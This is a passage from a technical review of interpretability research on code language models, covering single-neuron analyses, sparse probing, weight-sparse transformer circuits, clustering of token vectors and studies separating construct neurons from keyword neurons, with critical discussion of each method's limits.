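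The researchers used a separate test to find out how exclusive a neuron's concept is. They sorted the methods by one neuron's activation and took samples from the top and bottom thirds. They checked whether a second neuron was also more active on the top sample, using a Mann–Whitney U test, which compares two groups by rank. Pairs of high-entropy neurons tended to pass, which suggests that their concepts have rough copies elsewhere in the network. But passing only requires a statistically reliable tendency, so two neurons can pass even if many methods activate one strongly and the other weakly.

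### A number neuron and a string neuron

Saletta and Ferretti classified whole methods, so their results provide little evidence about token types. Sharma and colleagues looked at individual tokens in transformers. For each class, they took the neurons that their probe ranked highest and found the words that activated those neurons most strongly. Their published table lists one neuron from each of five models.

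| Model | Layer | Neuron | Top five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT (Python) | 5 | 519 | `79`, `104`, `78`, `118`, `99` |
| CodeGPT (Java) | 5 | 305 | `identity`, `break`, `interval`, `unit`, `class` |
| GraphCodeBERT | 5 | 246 | `boolean`, `CUSTOM`, `static`, `"default"`, `"gzip"` |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 654 | `protected`, `private`, `64`, `'o'`, `'0'` |
| UniXcoder | 0 | 625 | `END`, `byte`, `R`, `range`, `U` |

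Neuron 519 is the only one whose five words all have the same token type. Sharma and colleagues call it a "number neuron", their cleanest example of a neuron with a single meaning. Neuron 305 responds to both keywords and identifiers, which they think could be a sign of superposition or of a more general "text neuron".

They also describe two neurons in CodeBERT. One, neuron 717 in layer 7, responds mainly to strings but also to a parenthesis, which they attribute to either polysemanticity or noise. How they chose the neuron may also matter. They removed parentheses from the probe's training data, so the ranking could not penalize a neuron for responding to them.

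Neuron 47 in layer 0 has positive activations for numbers and negative ones for identifiers. Sharma and colleagues call it polysemantic, but it could equally encode a single scale with numbers at one end and identifiers at the other. Because it is in layer 0, its activations reflect how the model represents its vocabulary, not the surrounding code.

These seven neurons come from almost 70,000 coordinates across seven models, and most of them mix token types. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that firm conclusions are hard to draw and that research on English text has found clearer examples.

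### What a list of top words leaves out

The five words for neuron 519 are all whole numbers between 78 and 118. The neuron could produce this list if it responds to every number, if it responds only to whole numbers of about that size and not to `0` or `3.14`, or if it responds most strongly to numbers but almost as strongly to hundreds of other words. The list can't distinguish these cases because it includes only the words that activate the neuron most.

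To settle this, a researcher would have to run the model on a large body of code, set a threshold for "active", and count four things:

- true positives (TP): numbers on which the neuron is active
- false positives (FP): other tokens on which it is active
- false negatives (FN): numbers on which it is inactive
- true negatives (TN): other tokens on which it is inactive

Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of tokens activating the neuron that are numbers. Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of number tokens that activate it. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

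Suppose a corpus has 100,000 tokens, of which 5,000 are numbers. Here are two made-up neurons that could have the same top five words.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Active on numbers | 990 | 4,900 |
| Active on other tokens | 10 | 15,100 |
| Precision | 99% | 24.5% |
| Recall | 19.8% | 98% |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 84.8% |

Neither neuron detects numbers well. Neuron A responds to only one in five numbers, though it almost never responds to anything else. Neuron B responds to nearly every number, but most of its activity is for other things. Neuron A's high accuracy is misleading because numbers are so rare that a neuron that was never active would score 95%.

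*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how misleading top activations can be. One neuron in the smallest of the Pythia models, a family of general-purpose language models, responds to many unrelated word combinations, including "prime factors". But in a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who saw only those 20 would probably have concluded that the neuron responds to German words about beauty.

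Precision and recall can also mislead if the test data are unlike ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but they measured it on a data set in which titles were much more common than in ordinary text. When they counted all of the neuron's activations, less than half were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which the data set had rarely included. Tests of a number neuron should therefore use complete source files, with all their punctuation, comments and whitespace.

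### Probes limited to a few neurons

Gurnee and colleagues found these neurons by sparse probing, which limits a probe to at most *k* neurons. With *k* = 1, the probe uses only the most useful neuron, so the result is easier to interpret than the ranked weights of a probe that uses every neuron. Researchers can increase *k* to see how many neurons a probe needs to detect the property.

Because testing every set of *k* neurons is impractical, Gurnee and colleagues first discard neurons whose average activation hardly differs between examples with and without the property. For small *k*, they then use an algorithm that can find a provably optimal set among the remaining neurons. For larger *k*, they train a probe and keep the neurons with the largest weights, repeating with fewer neurons each time. Finally, they train a new probe on the chosen neurons.

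They applied this to more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Pythia's training data include code from GitHub, and one group of features was the programming language of a file. No group covered the token types of code. They averaged each neuron's activations over a whole file, trained probes to recognise the language from these averages, and then checked the best neurons token by token.

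One neuron in the billion-weight model is active on `return` in Go code but not in other languages, many of which share the keyword. Its activity therefore gives more information about the surrounding code than about the token's type. Many of the neurons that respond to a programming language were also inactive inside comments. Setting such a neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting text in the matching language but had little effect on other text. The effect varied by model. For a neuron that responds to French, prediction error on French text rose by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest.

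Even for these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron has only one meaning, because it might also respond to something so rare that random samples miss it.

In early layers, by contrast, many neurons distinguished a two-word phrase such as "social security" from phrases containing only one of its words, but each also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as superposition. Token types are also local patterns, mostly visible in the token itself or its close neighbours, so a model might well represent them the same way, but this is only an analogy.

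When a probe does badly with one neuron but well with several, the cause may be superposition, or the model may have separate neurons for narrower categories. For example, if a model had separate neurons for whole numbers, decimals and hexadecimal numbers, a probe would need all three to recognise numbers in general. Researchers can check for this, because only one of the three should be active on any given number. Gurnee and colleagues expect larger models to split broad features in this way. For instance, a single neuron for words in capitals might be replaced by separate ones for abbreviations, shouting and Python constants.

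They also point out that examining a single neuron can't establish superposition, which requires showing that the model has more features than neurons. So a mixed list of words like the one for neuron 305 is at most evidence of polysemanticity.

Sparse probing can overlook important neurons that duplicate the ones it has chosen, and it is affected by any accidental patterns in the labelled data. Gurnee and colleagues also applied it only to MLP hidden units, whereas neuron 519 is a dimension of the hidden state, which lacks a privileged basis. To check that hidden units are meaningful, they compared them with random combinations of the same units, and the best single units did better on two-word phrases. The same check on neuron 519 would show whether many random directions in that layer separate numbers just as well.

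### How a sparse model closes a string

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* provides more complete evidence, because the researchers traced what a neuron does from the input to the model's prediction. They trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few hidden-state dimensions, which discourages the model from spreading a concept across many dimensions.

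One of their 20 test tasks is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In `print("for")`, the model's vocabulary treats `("` as one token, and the model has to choose between `")` and `')`. It does so in three steps:

1. At the opening token, the first MLP block produces two signals. Number 985 is positive for both `("` and `('`, so it detects an opening quotation mark. Number 460 is positive for `("` and negative for `('`, so it tells them apart.
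2. An attention head in layer 10 uses signal 985 to find the opening mark. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and takes most of its information from the tokens that match best. Here the query is a positive constant and the key comes from signal 985, so the opening mark matches best.
3. The head copies signal 460 from the opening mark to the current position. The sign of the signal determines which closing token becomes more probable.

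Of units 985 and 460, one detects where a string begins and the other records which quotation mark opened it, so neither stands for the string token type. The paper's text calls both units neurons, but its diagram labels them as channels of the residual stream, or hidden-state dimensions.

The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads or writes one hidden-state dimension. To find circuits, the researchers trained a mask that switches nodes on or off, rewarding good task performance and using few nodes. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training data. After training the mask, they removed a few leftover nodes by hand.

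They tested the circuits in two ways:

- **Sufficiency:** they switched off every node outside the circuit. The remaining nodes still had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. (Guessing would give a loss of 0.69.)
- **Necessity:** they switched off only the nodes in the circuit and left the rest of the model intact. Performance on the tasks fell sharply.

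This is much stronger evidence than a list of top words, but it has limits. After switching nodes off, the researchers adjusted the scale and offset of the model's output, and they were unsure whether this is justified in general. Replacing the nodes' values with averages is also a lenient test. A stricter test would give each node outside the circuit values from other inputs at random, and in early experiments this was much harder to pass. The researchers also chose the three circuits they interpreted in detail because those circuits looked simple. When they checked nodes of the string circuit on ordinary training data, some but not all had exactly one meaning.

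Another of their circuits shows how a convincing label can be wrong. The model has to close a Python list with `]` or `]]`, depending on whether the list is nested. In this circuit, hidden-state dimension 1249 represents the average of an open-bracket signal over all the preceding tokens. Colouring ordinary code by its value would make it look like a counter of nesting depth, but the researchers could make the model choose the wrong ending by putting unmatched brackets in a comment, or by making a nested list so long that the average fell. The depth cell in the Linux network could be mislabelled in the same way.

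### Why the sparse model is a special case

The sparse models give clean signals, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary, "dense" models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the model worse at predicting code. Larger models improve the trade-off, but the researchers struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable.

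Without the restriction that produces these clean signals, neurons in an ordinary model can read from and write to every hidden-state dimension, and the model can often predict better by storing features in superposition. Finding a neuron for quotation marks in the sparse model therefore shows that a network can solve the task this way, but not that ordinary networks do. The circuits the researchers found in a dense model that predicted code equally well were about 16 times larger.

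*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports a similar gap for single weights. The study covers OpenAI's sparse coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the smallest Pythia model. A substantial share of the nonzero weights could be explained individually in the sparse models but not in the dense ones.

Sparse and dense models may still use similar methods. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on very long lists, which suggests that they too rely on some kind of average to count brackets. The OpenAI researchers then trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps called bridges that translate between their hidden states. They changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely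 to close a double-quoted string with a single quote.

That is evidence that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark, but it doesn't identify a single neuron that does so. The bridge can convert a change in one dimension of the sparse model into a change across all the dimensions of the dense one, so the dense model may represent the quote type only as a combination of many dimensions.

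## Which syntactic groups appear when token vectors are clustered without labels?

A search through single neurons will miss any token type that a model represents as a combination of many dimensions. Researchers can instead compare whole vectors, using an algorithm to group tokens whose vectors lie close together and then looking for what each group has in common. In two of the three code models studied this way, most groups contain tokens of one syntactic type, such as access modifiers or comparison operators. But spelling alone could produce much of this pattern, and even a group whose tokens all share one type doesn't show which neurons encode that type.

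### Why group first and label afterwards

A probe can find only the classes that researchers train it to recognise. If they train it to tell keywords from identifiers, it can't reveal that the model also separates loop counters from function names. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues raise this objection to earlier research on text models in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), and add that people bring their own biases to the choice of classes. They therefore group words before naming any classes. They call a group a concept if its members share something a person can name, such as a suffix, a grammatical role or a topic. A survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), follows this definition.

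Their method has four steps:

1. **Extract.** They ran 250,000 sentences of news through BERT and recorded each word's vector at every layer. Where BERT splits a word into pieces, they averaged the vectors of the pieces.
2. **Cluster.** They used hierarchical clustering, which merges occurrences of words step by step, as the redundancy studies did with neurons. Each step joins the two clusters whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between the vectors and the centres of their clusters. For clusters with *a* and *b* members, the increase is *ab*/(*a* + *b*) times the squared distance between the two centres. They stopped at 1,000 clusters per layer.
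3. **Label.** Three annotators looked at 279 clusters from the last layer, with the sentences the words came from. They decided whether each cluster was meaningful and what to call it.
4. **Align.** To compare layers, they matched clusters automatically with known categories, such as parts of speech. A cluster aligns with a category if at least 90% of its words belong to it.

The annotators found 243 of the 279 clusters (87%) meaningful. Some of these clusters reflected distinctions that standard grammatical tags don't make. For example, BERT had separate clusters for decimal numbers in percentages and in sums of money. Many clusters in the lowest layers consisted of words that shared a string of letters, while clusters that matched grammatical categories were more common in the middle and upper layers.

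Of the annotators' 174 labels, 152 concerned meaning and only one concerned syntax. This is probably partly because Dalvi and colleagues had removed closed-class words to save memory. These are the small, fixed sets of words, such as articles and prepositions, that carry much of English grammar, and they are the nearest English equivalent of a programming language's keywords.

*ConceptX* (2022) describes an annotation platform for this method. The platform automatically labels clusters that match a known linguistic category, and people label the rest.

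### Cheaper ways to cluster

Hierarchical clustering compares every pair of vectors, so its memory use grows with the square of their number. Dalvi and colleagues estimate that 200,000 vectors need about 400 GB. K-means needs much less memory. It starts with *K* points, assigns each vector to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the points stop moving.

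Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, compared the two methods on a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech. They used 600 clusters and counted a cluster as matching a tag if 95% of its words had that tag. They also measured coverage, the share of tags that at least one cluster matches.

| Method | Word occurrences | Peak memory | Clusters aligned | Tags covered |
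|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 245,000 | 450 GB | 47.8% | 60.0% |
| K-means, same data | 245,000 | not given | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| K-means, all data | 906,000 | 14 GB | 68.3% | 75.5% |

K-means did at least as well on the same data and better on more data. Fine-tuning had already pulled the vectors towards the tags, so these figures compare algorithms and don't measure what ordinary BERT has learned.

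K-means defines a cluster as the vectors nearest to one centre, so it can't reproduce clusters with irregular shapes. When Dalvi and colleagues assigned new words to the cluster with the nearest centre, the results were inaccurate because their clusters had such shapes.

In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) cluster tokens another way, by training a small network to replace each vector with the nearest of about 400 learned vectors and to rebuild the original from that replacement. Tokens that share a replacement form a concept. At 500,000 tokens, the method used 2.5 GB of memory, compared with 17.5 GB for K-means, but took slightly longer. They tested it on classifying news, film reviews and toxic comments, but not on code.

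### Six keywords, two groupings

The same tokens can form quite different clusters depending on which differences between their vectors are largest. Take this piece of Python:

```
for i in xs:
    if i: print(i)

[i for i in xs if i]
```

The keywords `for`, `in` and `if` each occur twice, first in ordinary statements and then in a list comprehension. Suppose a model has two neurons, one that depends on the keyword's spelling and one that depends on its role. The role has a small effect in an early layer and a large effect in a late layer.

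| Occurrence | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| `for`, statement | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| `in`, statement | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| `if`, statement | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| `for`, comprehension | (0, 1) | (0, 10) |
| `in`, comprehension | (3, 1) | (3, 10) |
| `if`, comprehension | (6, 1) | (6, 10) |

In the early layer, the best three clusters are the two `for`s, the two `in`s and the two `if`s, because occurrences of the same word are only 1 apart, while different words are at least 3 apart. In the late layer, the best two clusters are the statement keywords and the comprehension keywords, because the two roles are now 10 apart.

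If we compare both sets of clusters with token types, they score 100% because all six tokens are keywords. We would have to compare them with constructs to see that the late layer groups tokens by their role.

A linear probe, however, would classify the roles perfectly in both layers. In the early layer, the role neuron is 0 for statements and 1 for comprehensions, which is enough for the probe to separate them. Clustering detects only differences that are large compared with the others, so the vectors can contain information that doesn't show up as a cluster.

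The number of clusters also affects the score. With three clusters in the late layer, K-means has to split one of the two role groups, perhaps separating `if` from `for` and `in`. The split has no grammatical meaning, but alignment stays at 100%. With six clusters, each token has its own cluster and aligns with any category we assign to it.

### Clusters in three code models

Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, extended this approach to code and called it Code Concept Analysis, or CoCoA. They applied it to CodeBERT, UniXcoder and the generative model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. The programs came from CodeNet, a collection of submitted solutions to programming problems. They report using 30,000 programs in the main text but about 4,000 in the appendix.

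They removed tokens that occurred more than 15,000 times, such as `int`, `{` and `;`, which left about 310,000 tokens. Then they used K-means to form 350 clusters at each layer and discarded any with more than 15,000 members. They looked for three kinds of concept:

- **Lexical:** the tokens look alike, as `tab1`, `sum1` and `ans1` do. At least 80% of a cluster has to share a feature such as a prefix, a suffix or a style of capitals.
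- **Syntactic:** the tokens have the same place in the grammar, like `public`, `private` and `protected`. At least 90% of a cluster has to share a tag from Tree-sitter, a parser.
- **Semantic:** the tokens do similar things, like `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`. A language model assigns these labels.

The table gives the lexical and syntactic results for the last layer of each pretrained model, except that DeepSeek-Coder's prefix and suffix results come from layer 12 and its syntactic results from layer 27. The coverage percentages imply a total of 72 parser tags.

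| | CodeBERT | UniXcoder | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters aligned with a parser tag | 94% | 27% | 78% |
| Parser tags covered | 36 | 5 | 20 |
| Clusters with a shared prefix | 33% | 11% | 26% |
| Clusters with a shared suffix | 31% | 9% | 21% |

Lexical clusters were most common in the lower layers. Some remained in deeper layers inside syntactic groups, such as clusters of identifiers with the same ending. Syntactic alignment was highest in the early and middle layers, then levelled off or fell, with the sharpest drop in UniXcoder.

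Yin and colleagues found a different pattern when they trained probes to predict syntax-tree nodes. The probes' accuracy fell in the middle layers and recovered in the higher ones, where a generative model has to prepare valid code. This doesn't contradict the clustering result, because the two studies used different models. A probe can also recover syntax in a layer where other differences dominate the distances between vectors.

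### How much is spelling?

At the same 90% threshold, only 30% of BERT's last-layer clusters aligned with a part of speech, compared with CodeBERT's 94%, but the English task is harder because a word like "run" can be a noun or a verb. In code, spelling largely determines a token's type, so a cluster that contains only occurrences of `return` aligns with a single tag whether or not the model has used context.

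It isn't clear how many of CoCoA's clusters are like this. Hawasly and colleagues counted only clusters with more than five distinct words. Sharma and colleagues state no such minimum. Their prompt for the labelling model allows for clusters with just one distinct token, and one of its worked examples is a cluster made up entirely of dots.

Different words can also cluster together because they share spelling. If the vector for `sum1` is an average over its pieces, as in the BERT study, a piece it shares with `ans1` makes the two vectors more similar. Clustering the layer 0 vectors, which contain no context, would give a baseline for how much alignment spelling can produce. The high alignment in early layers suggests this baseline would be high.

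Using 350 clusters also makes alignment easier. Sharma and colleagues tried the elbow method, which looks for the point where adding clusters stops reducing the distances within clusters by much, but they found no clear point and chose the number by experiment. In CodeBERT, 328 aligned clusters cover only 36 tags, or about nine clusters per tag. The extra clusters may separate meaningful subtypes, such as different kinds of identifier, or just divide a type by spelling, and the alignment score does not distinguish between these cases.

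Token frequency also affects which groups appear. When Hawasly and colleagues removed the rarest and most frequent words from their data for Llama 2, the share of tags covered fell from 56% to 29%. CoCoA removes only very frequent tokens, but in code those include much of the punctuation and some of the keywords that mark where constructs begin and end. Its clusters therefore provide little evidence about how models represent the most common syntax.

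### Labels from a language model

Undergraduates with Java experience first labelled 500 clusters by hand. To speed up the labelling, Sharma and colleagues gave the lists of tokens to GPT-4o. Without seeing the code, it made mistakes such as calling `<` an opening bracket where the program used it to constrain a type. The researchers added lines of code, worked examples and rules for awkward cases to the prompt, and condensed 1,724 different labels into 43 semantic tags.

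They report that people found 95.8% of the new labels acceptable, though according to the appendix a single expert made these judgements. The semantic tags were better than the human ones for 83.2% of clusters, and the syntactic labels were better for 38.4% (the remainder includes ties). The expert also judged labels from GPT-4o, but the labelling model in the description of the experiments is Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the check may not apply to all the published labels.

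The improved prompt still encourages some errors. The labeling model has to name the tokens' role without first deciding whether they share one. The annotators of BERT's clusters had to decide that first, and they rejected 13%. (The code study does have a label for unclear roles, which was applied to 21 clusters.) The prompt also includes an instruction to label every `(` "Opening Parenthesis", which describes the token rather than its role. In another worked example, `returnBuffer` and `concatBuffer` get the label "Buffer Manipulation". The label is reasonable, but the code model might have grouped the names only because they share a suffix.

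Sharma and colleagues found that the 25 most common semantic tags accounted for the vast majority of clusters in all three models, and took this as a sign that the models learn similar concepts. But the labelling model chose from a fixed dictionary of tags, which would make the results look similar even if the clusters were quite different.

### Clusters after fine-tuning

Sharma and colleagues also fine-tuned CodeBERT and UniXcoder on three tasks: tagging each token with its syntax-tree type, detecting compilation errors, and recognising the programming language. The table shows how this affected the 350 clusters in the last layer.

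| | Pretrained | Token tagging | Compilation errors | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, aligned clusters | 328 | 341 | 306 | 295 |
| CodeBERT, tags covered | 36 | 55 | 25 | 21 |
| CodeBERT, shared prefix | 33% | 35% | 37% | 12% |
| UniXcoder, aligned clusters | 96 | 343 | 248 | 227 |
| UniXcoder, tags covered | 5 | 48 | 20 | 24 |
| UniXcoder, shared prefix | 11% | 32% | 34% | 23% |

Token tagging had the clearest effect, as expected, because the task trains the model to separate these tags. The clusters may also come largely from the training examples, since the task's 3,600 training programs and 400 validation programs add up to the 4,000 in the clustering data.

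For the other two tasks, Sharma and colleagues describe a modest loss of lexical and syntactic structure in favour of more abstract concepts. CodeBERT's syntactic alignment fell, but UniXcoder's more than doubled on both tasks. CodeBERT's shared prefixes and suffixes also became slightly more common after training on compilation errors. They write that only two or three clusters remained unaligned after language classification, but their results table lists 55 at the 90% threshold, up from 22 before fine-tuning.

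The figures for language classification are hard to compare with the rest because they come from programs in six languages, with about 165 tags instead of 72. To separate the effect of training from the effect of the data, one would have to cluster the pretrained model's vectors for the same six languages.

### Clusters after the code is rewritten

If clusters reflect what code does, they should persist when the code changes but its behaviour doesn't. Sharma and colleagues rewrote the programs in 11 ways and clustered the vectors again. They paired each old cluster with a new one to maximise total overlap, then measured each pair's Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens in both clusters divided by the number in at least one. The Cluster Sensitivity Index is 1 minus the average similarity, so 0 means the clusters did not change.

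| Change to the code | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Negate Boolean expressions | 0.23 |
| Replace `switch` with conditionals | 0.30 |
| Rename identifiers | 0.32 |
| Change the case of identifiers | 0.33 |
| Insert statements that do nothing | 0.42 |
| Reorder statements | 0.47 |

For two clusters of equal size, a sensitivity of 0.33 means they share about 80% of their members. The reported average sensitivity is 0.288, or 0.312 without the three comparisons that involve fine-tuned models. Two of those three have a sensitivity of exactly 0, which would mean fine-tuning left every cluster unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the changes in alignment in the previous table.

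Sharma and colleagues conclude that the clusters are robust, but they give no baseline for how much the clusters differ between runs on unchanged code. K-means depends on its random starting points, which is why Yu and colleagues ran it three times with different ones. Two runs on unchanged code might already differ by 0.2 or 0.3, which would mean that renaming identifiers has almost no effect. If the runs are identical, renaming moves about a fifth of the tokens. Adding code also lowers the similarity. A cluster of 100 tokens that keeps all its members and gains 25 from the inserted statements drops to 0.8.

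### Explaining predictions with clusters

The final part of CoCoA uses clusters to explain individual predictions. It starts with Integrated Gradients, a method that estimates how much each token contributed to a model's output. The method gradually changes the input from a neutral baseline *x′* to the actual input *x* and tracks how sensitive the output *F* is along the way. The contribution of coordinate *i* is

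- (*x_i* − *x′_i*) × the average of ∂*F*/∂*x_i* on the path from *x′* to *x*

A token's score is the sum of its coordinates. CoCoA keeps the highest-scoring tokens that together make up 50% of the total, and a logistic regression classifier assigns each token's vector to a cluster. Suppose the model classifies a program as PHP and `<` has a high score. The token is hard to interpret on its own, but if its cluster contains PHP opening tags (`<?`) instead of comparison operators, the reason for the prediction becomes clearer.

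Three researchers judged such explanations for language classification. The top token was enough to explain the prediction in 24.3% of cases, and the cluster helped in another 37.0%. Neither was enough in the remaining 38.7%. The judges also saw a language model's account of the cluster. The prompt for that account names the programming language and asks whether the cluster helps to predict that language, which could produce persuasive explanations for clusters that had nothing to do with the prediction.

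Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) introduced the procedure in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*. They withheld the predicted and correct labels from the language model to avoid this bias. They also tested whether the text models used the concepts. Removing the most important concept from a model's internal representation changed up to 46% of predictions. CoCoA's user study shows that people find clusters helpful, but not that code models rely on them.

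Results from text models suggest that the choice of clustering algorithm matters for such a test. Yu and colleagues (2026) removed a concept by subtracting the part of the vector that points along the cluster's average. In Llama 2, removing K-means concepts changed the model's confidence less than removing hierarchical ones in all three tasks. On film reviews, the change was 0.023 for K-means and 0.041 for hierarchical clustering.

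### From clusters back to neurons

Even if a model uses a concept, the concept's cluster doesn't show which neurons represent it. In the made-up example, one neuron has the value *s* for spelling and the other has the value *r* for role. If we rotate the axes, the two neurons become (*s* + *r*)/√2 and (*s* − *r*)/√2. Every distance between tokens stays the same, so K-means can find the same clusters, but both neurons now mix spelling and role. The same is true with 768 dimensions, so a clean cluster of keywords could come from a single keyword neuron or from a small contribution from every dimension.

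Researchers can use the clusters as classes for a probe to find the neurons that encode them. Dalvi and colleagues tried this in BERT with the ranking method from the redundancy studies. They needed 19 neurons to recognise a group of Muslim names found by clustering, against 74 for a standard category of all personal names. They took this as evidence of specialised neurons, but the two probes used different data sets, and a narrow class may be easier to recognise. Sharma and colleagues did not try this for code, although their clusters would supply classes that a parser doesn't distinguish, such as mathematical functions.

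## Does a neuron respond to the construct or only to its keyword?

A neuron that is active in every `for` loop may respond to loops, or just to the word `for`. The two nearly always occur together in ordinary code, so neither a list of top tokens nor a cluster can separate them. In two 2026 studies, Wilam tried to separate them by comparing real uses of a construct with code that contains only its keyword. *CSP-Atlas* (May) covers OpenAI's sparse Python model, and *What, Where, and How* (July) covers two ordinary code models in Python and Rust.

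Both studies found neurons that are active for the construct and inactive for the stray keyword, though the sparse model has very few of them. Some of these neurons may respond only to how the code ends, because both studies record activations at the last token. A later study of another model recorded activations at the keyword itself, and its results suggest that the neurons respond partly to the construct and partly to the keyword.

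### Code with the keyword but not the construct

*CSP-Atlas* covers 106 concepts. Forty-three are types of AST node, such as `For`, `Import` and `ListComp` (a list comprehension). The other 63 are builtins, the functions, types and exceptions that Python provides without an import, such as `len`, `dict` and `ValueError`. For each pair of a construct and a builtin, Wilam generated 50 short pieces of code, for example `for` loops that use `range`. The versions differ in their variable names, in whether the code sits at the top level, in a function or in a class method, and in whether unrelated code comes before or after it. Wilam discarded versions on which the model's prediction error was very high, which left 63,800 prompts.

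The contrast prompts, which contain the keyword without the construct, exist for 58 of the concepts (24 constructs and 34 builtins), because the rest have no distinctive keyword token. Here is a made-up set for `pass`, with one line for each of the five contexts in the study:

```
note = "the pass rate"
x = 1  # pass
passenger_count = 5
{"pass": True}
print("pass the salt")
```

A program checked that each prompt was valid Python, that it did not contain the construct, and that the tokenizer still produced the keyword's token. The data card on Hugging Face lists 2,848 of these prompts, or about 49 per concept.

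### From activations to sets of neurons

A neuron here is an MLP output dimension, so each of the model's eight layers has 2,048 of them. The method has five steps:

1. **Record.** Run each prompt through the model once and record every neuron's activation at the last token.
2. **Threshold.** Call a neuron active if the absolute value of its activation is above ε, which is 0.001, 0.1 or 0.5.
3. **Filter.** For each pair of a construct and a builtin, keep the neurons that are active in at least *C* of the 50 versions, where *C* is 20%, 50% or 80%.
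4. **Intersect.** For a construct, keep only the neurons that pass the filter with every builtin. For a builtin, keep only those that pass with every construct. Call this set *A*.
5. **Compare.** Apply the same threshold and filter to the contrast prompts. Call this set *B*.

Neurons in *A* but not *B* are called concept-only, those in both sets are shared, and those in *B* but not *A* are token-only. The concept fraction is the fraction of neurons in *A* that are concept-only.

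Suppose a layer has eight neurons, the construct is `break`, and there are only three builtins.

| Prompts | Neurons that pass the filter |
|---|---|
| `break` with `len` | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| `break` with `range` | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| `break` with `print` | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| the word "break" without the construct | 3, 4, 7 |

Neurons 5 and 6 depend on the builtin, so the intersection removes them and *A* is {1, 2, 3}. *B* is {3, 4, 7}. Neurons 1 and 2 are therefore concept-only, neuron 3 is shared, and neurons 4 and 7 are token-only. The concept fraction is 2/3, or 67%.

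The sets are not enough to justify these names. With *C* at 80%, neuron 1 could be active in 39 of 50 contrast prompts (78%) and still count as concept-only. Neurons 4 and 7 might respond to strings and comments in general, not to the word "break". Neuron 3 might be active on all Python code.

### Concept fractions in the sparse model

Wilam divides the 24 constructs with keywords into two groups. One contains six short statements: `import`, `from … import`, `break`, `continue`, `pass` and `assert`. The other contains the remaining 18 constructs, including `for`, `while`, `if`, `return` and function definitions. The table shows each group's concept fraction by layer, with ε at 0.001 and *C* at 80%.

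| Layer | Six short statements | 18 other constructs | 34 builtins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 23.1% | 6.3% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 26.9% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 30.4% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 23.4% | 9.7% | 4.4% |
| 7 | 17.6% | 6.1% | 2.6% |

In layer 1, nearly every neuron that is active for a construct is also active for the stray keyword. The fraction is highest in layers 5 and 6. Averaged over all layers, it depends on the settings as follows:

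| ε | Constructs, *C* = 20% / 50% / 80% | Builtins, *C* = 20% / 50% / 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% / 3.4% / 8.3% | 0.4% / 1.2% / 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 8.5% / 8.5% / 8.5% | 1.5% / 1.5% / 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 9.9% / 9.9% / 9.8% | 0.5% / 0.5% / 0.3% |

Constructs score at least 2.8 times as high as builtins at all nine settings. But the average for constructs never exceeds 9.9%, so at a typical layer about nine in ten neurons active for a construct are also active for its stray keyword.

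At the lowest threshold, the construct average rises fivefold as the filter becomes stricter. This may be partly because neurons active in 20% to 80% of the contrast prompts drop out of *B* and so can count as concept-only. At the two higher thresholds, the filter makes almost no difference.

### The ten neurons behind 62.5%

The abstract of *CSP-Atlas* gives a much higher share of concept-only neurons, up to 62.5% of the most strongly active neurons. This figure comes from layer 5 with ε at 0.5 and *C* at 80%, where the group totals are very small.

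| Group | Concept-only | Shared | Total | Concept fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six short statements | 10 | 6 | 16 | 62.5% |
| 18 other constructs | 32 | 23 | 55 | 58.2% |
| 34 builtins | 0 | 36 | 36 | 0% |

The 62.5% is 10 neurons out of 16, summed over six constructs. These constructs average fewer than three active neurons each, in a layer of 2,048. If one of the ten were also active for the stray keyword, the figure would drop to 56%, below that of the other 18 constructs.

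Layer 5 is also exceptional. The two groups of constructs together have a concept fraction of 59% there, compared with an average of 9.8% over all eight layers, so the other seven layers must average about 3%.

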